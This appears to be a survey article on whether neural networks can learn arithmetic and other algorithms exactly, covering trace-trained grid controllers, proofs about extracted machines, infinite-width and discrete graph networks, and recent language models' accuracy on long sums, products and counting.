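### One column of binary addition

The expert for binary addition has 11 states. It adds the second number to the first one digit at a time, from right to left, and puts a plus sign in the row below to mark the column it is working on. Suppose the grid contains 11+1, which is three plus one. After nine steps, the marker is under the last digit of 11 and the expert is at the 1 on the far right. It continues like this:

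| Step | Reads | Writes | Moves | Internal state afterwards (not in the trace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | blank | down | holding a 1 |
| 11 | blank | blank | left | holding a 1 |
| 12 | blank | blank | left | holding a 1 |
| 13 | + (the marker) | + | up | holding a 1 |
| 14 | 1 | 0 | left | carrying |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | left | carrying |
| 16 | blank | 1 | down | returning to the marker |

The top row now begins with 100, which is four. In the remaining 13 steps, the expert moves the marker one column to the left, finds no more digits to add, erases both plus signs and stops.

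If the digit in step 10 had been a 0, the expert would have read the same symbols in steps 11 to 14 but written a 1 in step 14 instead of a 0. A controller can match both traces only if h still differs between them at step 14. The traces don't specify what to remember, so the controller has to learn this during training.

### From three digits to 5,000

Papazov and colleagues trained nine DFSTs on each of four tasks, varying the number of training steps and the learning-rate schedule:

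| Task | Training traces | Longest number in training | Longest number tested | Runs that passed all tests at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

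A controller passed only if it matched every action the expert took. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 1s takes 50,070,010 actions. Two standard recurrent networks also passed on both binary tasks, in one run each, so the success doesn't depend on the DFST's design.

The tests at each length used ten random pairs of numbers and every pair in which each number repeats a single digit. All nine binary-addition runs passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but four failed on repeated digits. Random numbers rarely produce the long carries on which the Neural GPU failed, whereas adding 111…1 to itself sends the first carry through every remaining digit. At one point in training, one recurrent network passed the random tests at 5,000 digits but handled repeated digits only up to length 526. It passed both kinds of test after another 400,000 updates.

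The training traces don't determine the right rule. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state machine that produces exactly the expert's trace on all 196 pairs of binary numbers with up to three digits, but stops at the fourth digit of the first number.

Five of six softmax DFSTs trained on binary addition passed the tests at 5,000 digits, even though all six were large enough to represent the false rule. In a softmax DFST, each column of the matrices is a set of probabilities. Papazov and colleagues conclude that gradient descent has a helpful bias in this setup, but they can't yet explain it. The expert has fewer states than the false machine, so a bias toward short descriptions would favor the expert here. Papazov and colleagues caution that their results don't show that training always finds the simplest controller.

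### An interpreter from 75 traces

In the most ambitious experiment, the expert is an interpreter for Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The grid contains both this table and the input. For example, the rule "in state 0, on reading 1, write 0, move right and go to state 2" becomes a row with the symbols 1, blank, L, 0, S, 0, 0 and R, where L and S encode the state numbers 0 and 2.

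A DFST with 4,335 parameters learned to follow such tables from 75 traces of five Turing machines, with inputs of at most five symbols. It passed tests with 500-symbol inputs on those five machines and on five new ones, including machines that copy or reverse their input. The longest test trace had 15.3 million actions. With half as many training updates, it passed the 500-symbol tests on only eight of the ten machines.

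### Extracting a machine and proving it right

Tests can't prove that a controller is exact, however long the inputs. Papazov and colleagues show that no algorithm can take any two grid controllers and calculate how long the test inputs must be to settle whether the two always agree. For example, two controllers could simulate the same program for as many steps as the input has symbols, and act differently only if the program has stopped by then. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient test length, running the tests would show whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide for all programs.

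They therefore turned trained networks into small discrete machines and examined those. One method records h while the controller works through a sample of problems. It groups vectors that lie within a set distance of each other and treats each group as a state. If a state leads to several groups on the same symbol, the method merges those groups. If a state would need two different actions for the same symbol, the groups are too broad, so the method halves the distance and starts again. For binary addition, this gave a machine with 22 states, twice as many as the expert has.

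The other method works on softmax DFSTs and resembles the hardening of logic gate networks. Further training adds a growing penalty of

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

for each column of probabilities. The penalty is 0.5 for two equal probabilities, 0.18 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 when one option is certain. After 5,000 updates, the method keeps only the most likely option in each column. This gave 17 states for binary addition and 28 for the interpreter. Softmax DFSTs couldn't fit even very small training sets in decimal arithmetic.

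The proof that an extracted machine matches the expert divides the work into phases, such as walking left to the marker while holding a 1. Each phase pairs one of the expert's states with one or more states of the extracted machine. For every symbol that can occur in a phase, the proof checks that both machines write the same symbol, make the same move and enter the same next phase. For the first binary addition machine, the proof needs 27 phases and 50 checks. Both machines start on the same grid, so they read the same symbol and act alike, and by induction their grids stay identical for any number of steps. A separate argument shows that no other symbols can occur in a phase, however long the numbers are.

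Papazov and colleagues give eight such proofs, covering all four arithmetic tasks and the interpreter. The language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs. The researchers verified the arguments, and a program checks the finite lists. One proof for the interpreter excludes empty inputs because that extracted machine has no action for a blank cell at the first step.

### Does the proof cover the network?

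These proofs apply to the extracted machines. To carry over to the networks, they need assumptions that the experiments support but don't prove.

Recording more runs must not change the machine that the grouping method extracts. The machine for the interpreter stopped changing at run 23 of 100, but the one for decimal multiplication did so only at run 1,870 of 2,000, so there is much weaker evidence that further runs would leave it unchanged.

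With the softmax method, h must stay close enough to a single 1 that the right action has the highest score at every step and on every input. In the sharpened networks, every column's largest probability was within about two ten-millionths of 1, but that alone doesn't guarantee h will stay close enough. If one ten-millionth of the value in the right position leaked away at each step and never returned, less than 1% would be left after 50 million steps. Some softmax DFSTs passed the 5,000-digit tests even before sharpening, so leaks evidently didn't build up that badly there, but those tests don't cover every length.

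### Exactness in infinitely wide networks

Another line of work proves exactness for the trained networks themselves, under strong idealizations. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, train on single instructions, each covering a small block of bits, instead of whole sums or traces. Forty instructions are enough to add any of the 1,048,576 possible pairs of 10-bit numbers. The network applies all the matching instructions at once, and its rounded output becomes its next input. For the binary sum 10 + 11, the left column gives 0 with a carry and the right column gives 1, so the answer is 101 after one round. Longer carries take more rounds.

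The proof concerns networks with one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units. In that limit, a formula known as the neural tangent kernel gives the average output of a trained network. An output bit gets a positive contribution from a matching instruction that sets it to 1, and a smaller negative one from each instruction that would set it but doesn't match. For addition, the total always has the right sign if there are fewer than four negative contributions, and there is never more than one. Individual networks vary around the average because their starting weights are random, but averaging the outputs of enough networks gives the right bits with any desired probability below 1. The number of networks needed grows roughly as the square of the number of bits.

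The theorem also covers multiplication and an instruction that can be used to build any program. But it requires an encoding that puts all training inputs at right angles to one another, and handling longer numbers means training a new network. For addition and multiplication, Back de Luca and colleagues checked the result by calculating the infinite-width average. They trained actual networks, with 50,000 hidden units each, only for the task of rearranging bits.

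*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to graphs, where every node applies the same learned instructions and exchanges messages with its neighbors. The number of instructions stays constant or grows only with the logarithm of the largest permitted graph size. The result covers breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting node, depth-first search, and the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths. The proof still requires infinite width and averaging over many networks, and it limits each node's memory and number of neighbors. The hard cutoff that turns each output into bits is built in by the designers rather than learned in training.

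### Discrete states on graphs

Finite networks can also follow graph algorithms exactly if the design keeps their states discrete. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) describes networks that keep each node and edge in one of a fixed set of states and use hard-maximum attention to give each node exactly one message per step. Numbers such as edge lengths are kept separate from the states. The network can copy these numbers, add them or increase them by 1, but it uses them only to break ties between equally good messages.

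Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained these networks on six graph algorithms, using graphs of at most 16 nodes. On test graphs of up to 1,600 nodes, the networks got every node right in all five runs. In breadth-first search at the largest size, a comparison network without discrete states got 98.5% of the nodes right but 0.0% of the graphs entirely right. Because there are finitely many states and messages, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check every possible transition, which guarantees the right answer on graphs of any size.

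Their networks need more supervision in training than a DFST does. They train on hints that give the correct state of every node and edge after each step, while the traces for a DFST omit the expert's internal state. Papazov and colleagues also mention an older method, the Neural Programmer-Interpreter. In 2017, other researchers proved that it could perform decimal addition exactly. Its training traces show which subprogram is running and when it returns.

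### Who supplies the steps?

All of these methods start from a known algorithm. Papazov and colleagues wrote an expert program for every task, the instructions for the wide networks amount to the rules of an adding circuit, and the hints come from running a textbook algorithm. For binary addition, the resulting machine uses more states than the expert program to do the same thing.

Traces without internal states would be more useful if they came from someone whose method nobody had written down. Papazov and colleagues compare the learner to a student who watches a teacher at a blackboard. But a teacher makes mistakes and doesn't always work in the same order, while their experts were programs that always did the same thing in the same situation.

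Even a simple algorithm can be hard to learn without the intermediate steps. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their discrete networks on breadth-first search without these hints, none reached a perfect score even on the validation graphs. The best networks mostly used their states to number the nodes by distance from the start, so a network with k states failed beyond distance k. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova recommend allowing as few states as possible. They argue that a network with two node states and two edge states, which are enough for breadth-first search, could get a perfect score on sufficiently varied graphs only by learning a rule that works on graphs of any size.

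## Do large language models have the same problem?

The strongest language models of late 2026 still make mistakes on tasks with an exact rule, but they now do long arithmetic well when they can write out their reasoning. In an October 2026 test, three leading models correctly multiplied all numbers of up to 20 digits and made mistakes only on sums of 300 digits or more. Counting identical items is still hard for them, and written reasoning usually doesn't help. These results measure how often the models fail, but they don't establish whether the models have learned the exact rule and sometimes misapply it, or have learned only a close approximation.

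### The claim of June 2025

György and colleagues claimed in June 2025 that even the most advanced systems regularly fail at easy deduction, and blamed training that aims at low average error. They cited failures on short word problems about family relations, on counting and simple ciphers, and on travel planning, where GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time. They conceded that newer models often avoid the reported failures, but pointed out that people had always found new ones of the same kind.

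Two studies were especially influential. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues argued that transformers struggle with tasks that combine many steps, such as long multiplication. In 2024, GSM-Symbolic took 100 grade-school math problems and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. The 25 models tested tended to do worse on the variants, and the researchers concluded that the models don't reason logically.

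The second result now looks weaker. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, all open-weight, with statistics that account for the similarity between variants of one problem. Only eight showed a significant change. The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals, which explains half of these cases. Długosz and colleagues did not retest OpenAI's models or the harder variants with an added clause, which had cut accuracy by up to 65% in 2024.

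*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 problems. It reports that the stronger models mostly handle changes in format and wording, but do badly on questions with an impossible premise, which they should decline to answer.

### Long sums and products

Models from 2025 were unreliable at plain addition. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, asking for just the answer. Most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits, and accuracy fell further as the numbers got longer.

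Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested newer models on 31 October 2026, with 20 problems at each of eleven lengths. The models in this table reasoned in writing before answering, apparently without tools. It shows how many problems they got right:

| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (of 60) | Sums of 300 digits (of 20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products of 2 to 20 digits (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
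| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

Many of the failures occurred because the model reached the limit of 32,768 tokens per reply. These include nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 failures and most failures by the three models below it. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished all their wrong answers well within the limit. Those answers had between 1 and 637 wrong digits and looked just like correct ones.

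The strongest language models no longer quickly fail at arithmetic as the numbers grow to these lengths, at least when they reason in writing. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures (2026)*, a survey from February, still says that language models fail this way, especially at multiplication.

### What writing down a step changes

The two tests used different models and instructions, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement comes from written reasoning. But there is a clear reason why it should help.

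A model that gives only the answer has to start with the leftmost digit, which may depend on all the others. To find the first digit of 3,472 + 2,527, it must determine whether 472 + 527 reaches 1,000. The sum is 999, so the answer begins with 5. If the second number were 2,528, the answer would begin with 6. This is much like comparing two numbers, where one decision depends on every digit and the margin is tiny.

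Many of the mistakes Bie and colleagues found were at this kind of boundary. The models carried a 1 when the column to the right added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. Together with misaligned digits, these errors accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 63% of GPT-5's.

If the model instead writes out the addition from right to left, each step combines two digits and a carry, so there are only 200 cases. Writing also makes the carry discrete, because the model has to write either 0 or 1. As with the controllers that work on a grid, small inaccuracies don't build up from step to step. Writing the steps out doesn't correct a wrong symbol, though, and the model still has to find the right digits in a text that keeps getting longer.

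Models have also become better at answering questions without writing out the steps. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scores above 50% this way on questions that require five or six linked steps.

### Why transformers fail to learn direct multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small 2-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. It wrote the answer from the last digit to the first. It got about 81% of the digits right, but fewer than 1% of its answers were entirely correct. A 12-layer transformer did no better.

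Each digit of a product depends on a running total. If a₀ and b₀ are the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the ones before them, and so on, the total for position k is

tₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from tₖ₋₁

The last digit of tₖ goes into the answer and the rest is carried. For 47 × 86:

- t₀ = 7 × 6 = 42, so write 2 and carry 4
- t₁ = 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 + 4 = 84, so write 4 and carry 8
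- t₂ = 4 × 8 + 8 = 40, so write 0 and carry 4
- t₃ = 4, so write 4

The product is 4,042. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, each middle digit of the result depends on up to four single-digit products, plus a carry that depends on all the lower positions. With ordinary training, the network learned the two lowest digits, the highest digit and eventually the third-lowest, but never the four in between.

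Bai and colleagues solved this in two ways. First, they included written partial products in the training examples, then removed them a few tokens at a time until only the problem and the answer remained. The resulting network got every test product right. Second, they trained a network without any written steps but added a term to the loss that trained two attention heads to encode the running total tₖ. This network reached 99% accuracy. So a two-layer transformer can represent the calculation but doesn't learn it from answers alone.

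The difficulty also depends on the kind of network. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a network with 321 parameters that repeatedly applies one small learned rule to every cell of its input. The network trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

Language models that multiply directly can give answers that are close but wrong. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on numbers of up to four digits and found accuracies between 25% and 61%. When one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, gave a wrong answer, it was off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. This model seems to track the size of the product and the parity of its digits better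 than the digits themselves. The Llama and Gemma models did not show this parity pattern.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each step is right with probability p, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the answer. Then n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to s:

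n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting 1,000 steps right | Steps until the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |
| 99.999% | 99% | 69,314 |

A test with short problems can barely distinguish the last three rows, but on long tasks the difference is enormous.

To measure this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

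The models' mistakes weren't independent. When the researchers put wrong totals into earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns but were still affected by earlier errors, while models that reasoned in writing were not. Models can also correct a mistake, which the formula doesn't account for.

Reinforcement learning can lower the error rate too. Given the whole task in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained from V3 with reinforcement learning, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. R1 reasons in writing, so comparing it with V3 doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

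Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers resembles the 0/1 loss more than cross-entropy does, because any error that makes the answer wrong loses the full reward. But it still maximizes an average over the training problems, and failures on rare inputs barely lower that average.

### Counting identical items

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested how well 205 models could count a row of identical items, such as the letter a repeated with commas in between, without tools. A model's limit is the length beyond which it is wrong more often than right. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5's limit was 317.

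The researchers could switch written reasoning on and off in 77 models. The median change in the limit was zero, even though reasoning typically used 224 times as many output tokens. On a different task, tracking four objects as they swap places, reasoning helped 12 of 13 models and raised the median limit 4.6-fold.

Dai and Fan attribute the difference to what a note can refer to. A model can write down where the objects are after the third swap and then look up the fourth swap. But if it writes that it has counted 40 identical items, nothing in the row shows which item is the 41st.

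The limit also depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as which character separates the items. One leading model could count 89 a's separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). The mistakes also follow a pattern. In one scan, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers beyond its limit were exactly 100 too low.

Beyond the limit, early layers in six open-weight models still contained some information about the count, but it didn't reach the answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also concludes that the failure lies in passing information through the network.

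### What a tool can't fix

A program adds or counts by an exact rule outside the network. With code execution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made very few errors on the sums in the study by Bie and colleagues. It made those errors when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that tools become necessary when a model has to track a changing state over many steps. It tested twelve models, including the older reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

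But the model has to give the tool the right input. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of identical items into a tool call, both copied it exactly only up to a few hundred items, so for longer rows even a perfect counting program would be counting an inaccurate copy.

Tools also don't help when a model misunderstands the question. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared methods of solving GSM-Symbolic problems and found that having the model write a program was the least robust to changes in names and numbers. The model could already do grade-school arithmetic reliably in writing, so a program offered little benefit.

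### Occasional slips or an inexact rule?

One interpretation is that these models have learned the rules and their remaining errors are slips that are becoming rarer. People who know how to add would also make mistakes in a 1,000-digit sum. The carry errors in the 2025 models partly support this view, because Bie and colleagues found that they often behaved like independent accidents, each with the same small probability.

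The other interpretation is that the models never learned the exact rule, and better training has only moved the failures to rarer inputs. The dependence on irrelevant details supports this. The models' counting depended on the separator, which wouldn't happen if they were following a counting rule. GPT-5 also added more accurately when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits each.

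The same mistake can be both an accident and the result of a wrong rule. If random disturbances inside the network change a carry only when the decision is close, the errors look accidental, but they happen because the margin is too small. Mohsenvand ran each model only once per problem. Repeating each problem many times would help to distinguish the two explanations, since accidents should vary from run to run, while a wrong rule should keep failing on the same inputs.

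Success in hard mathematics doesn't settle whether language models learn exact rules. Language models have won medals at international competitions, and Bolton and colleagues cite the models' part in resolving open research problems, including some Erdős conjectures, and a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September 2026. But an exact rule has to work on every input, while a research problem needs only one correct proof, and people or proof-checking software can discard the failed attempts.

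Average scores on arithmetic are also incomplete evidence. Even 120 correct products out of 120 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. The 100 sums may also have missed the hardest cases. If their digits were random, there was only about a 1% chance that any of them contained a carry passing through six or more columns in a row. The results are therefore weak evidence about adding 1 to a long row of nines, the kind of sum on which the Neural GPU failed.

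Longer tests can't close this gap completely. Mohsenvand proves that when each step can read all the earlier ones, as in written reasoning, for any finite set of tests there is a network that passes them all and fails on a longer run. In the proof, an attention head pushes the network slightly toward the wrong answer, and the push grows with the number of steps until it exceeds the margin. The theorem doesn't show that any current language model is such a network.

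The guarantee becomes possible if each step uses only a small part of the work. In Mohsenvand's system, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters receives three cells of a worksheet at a time, chosen by ordinary software. Only 2,446 different inputs are possible, and the trained model answered all of them correctly. The system is therefore exact on numbers of any length, as long as the software follows the pencil-and-paper method correctly and the model runs on hardware where it has passed this test. It solved all 220 problems in the comparison, while the same model without the worksheet solved at most 23. But the guarantee doesn't cover deciding what to calculate. A version trained for conversation got about 7% of word problems wrong when turning them into calculations.
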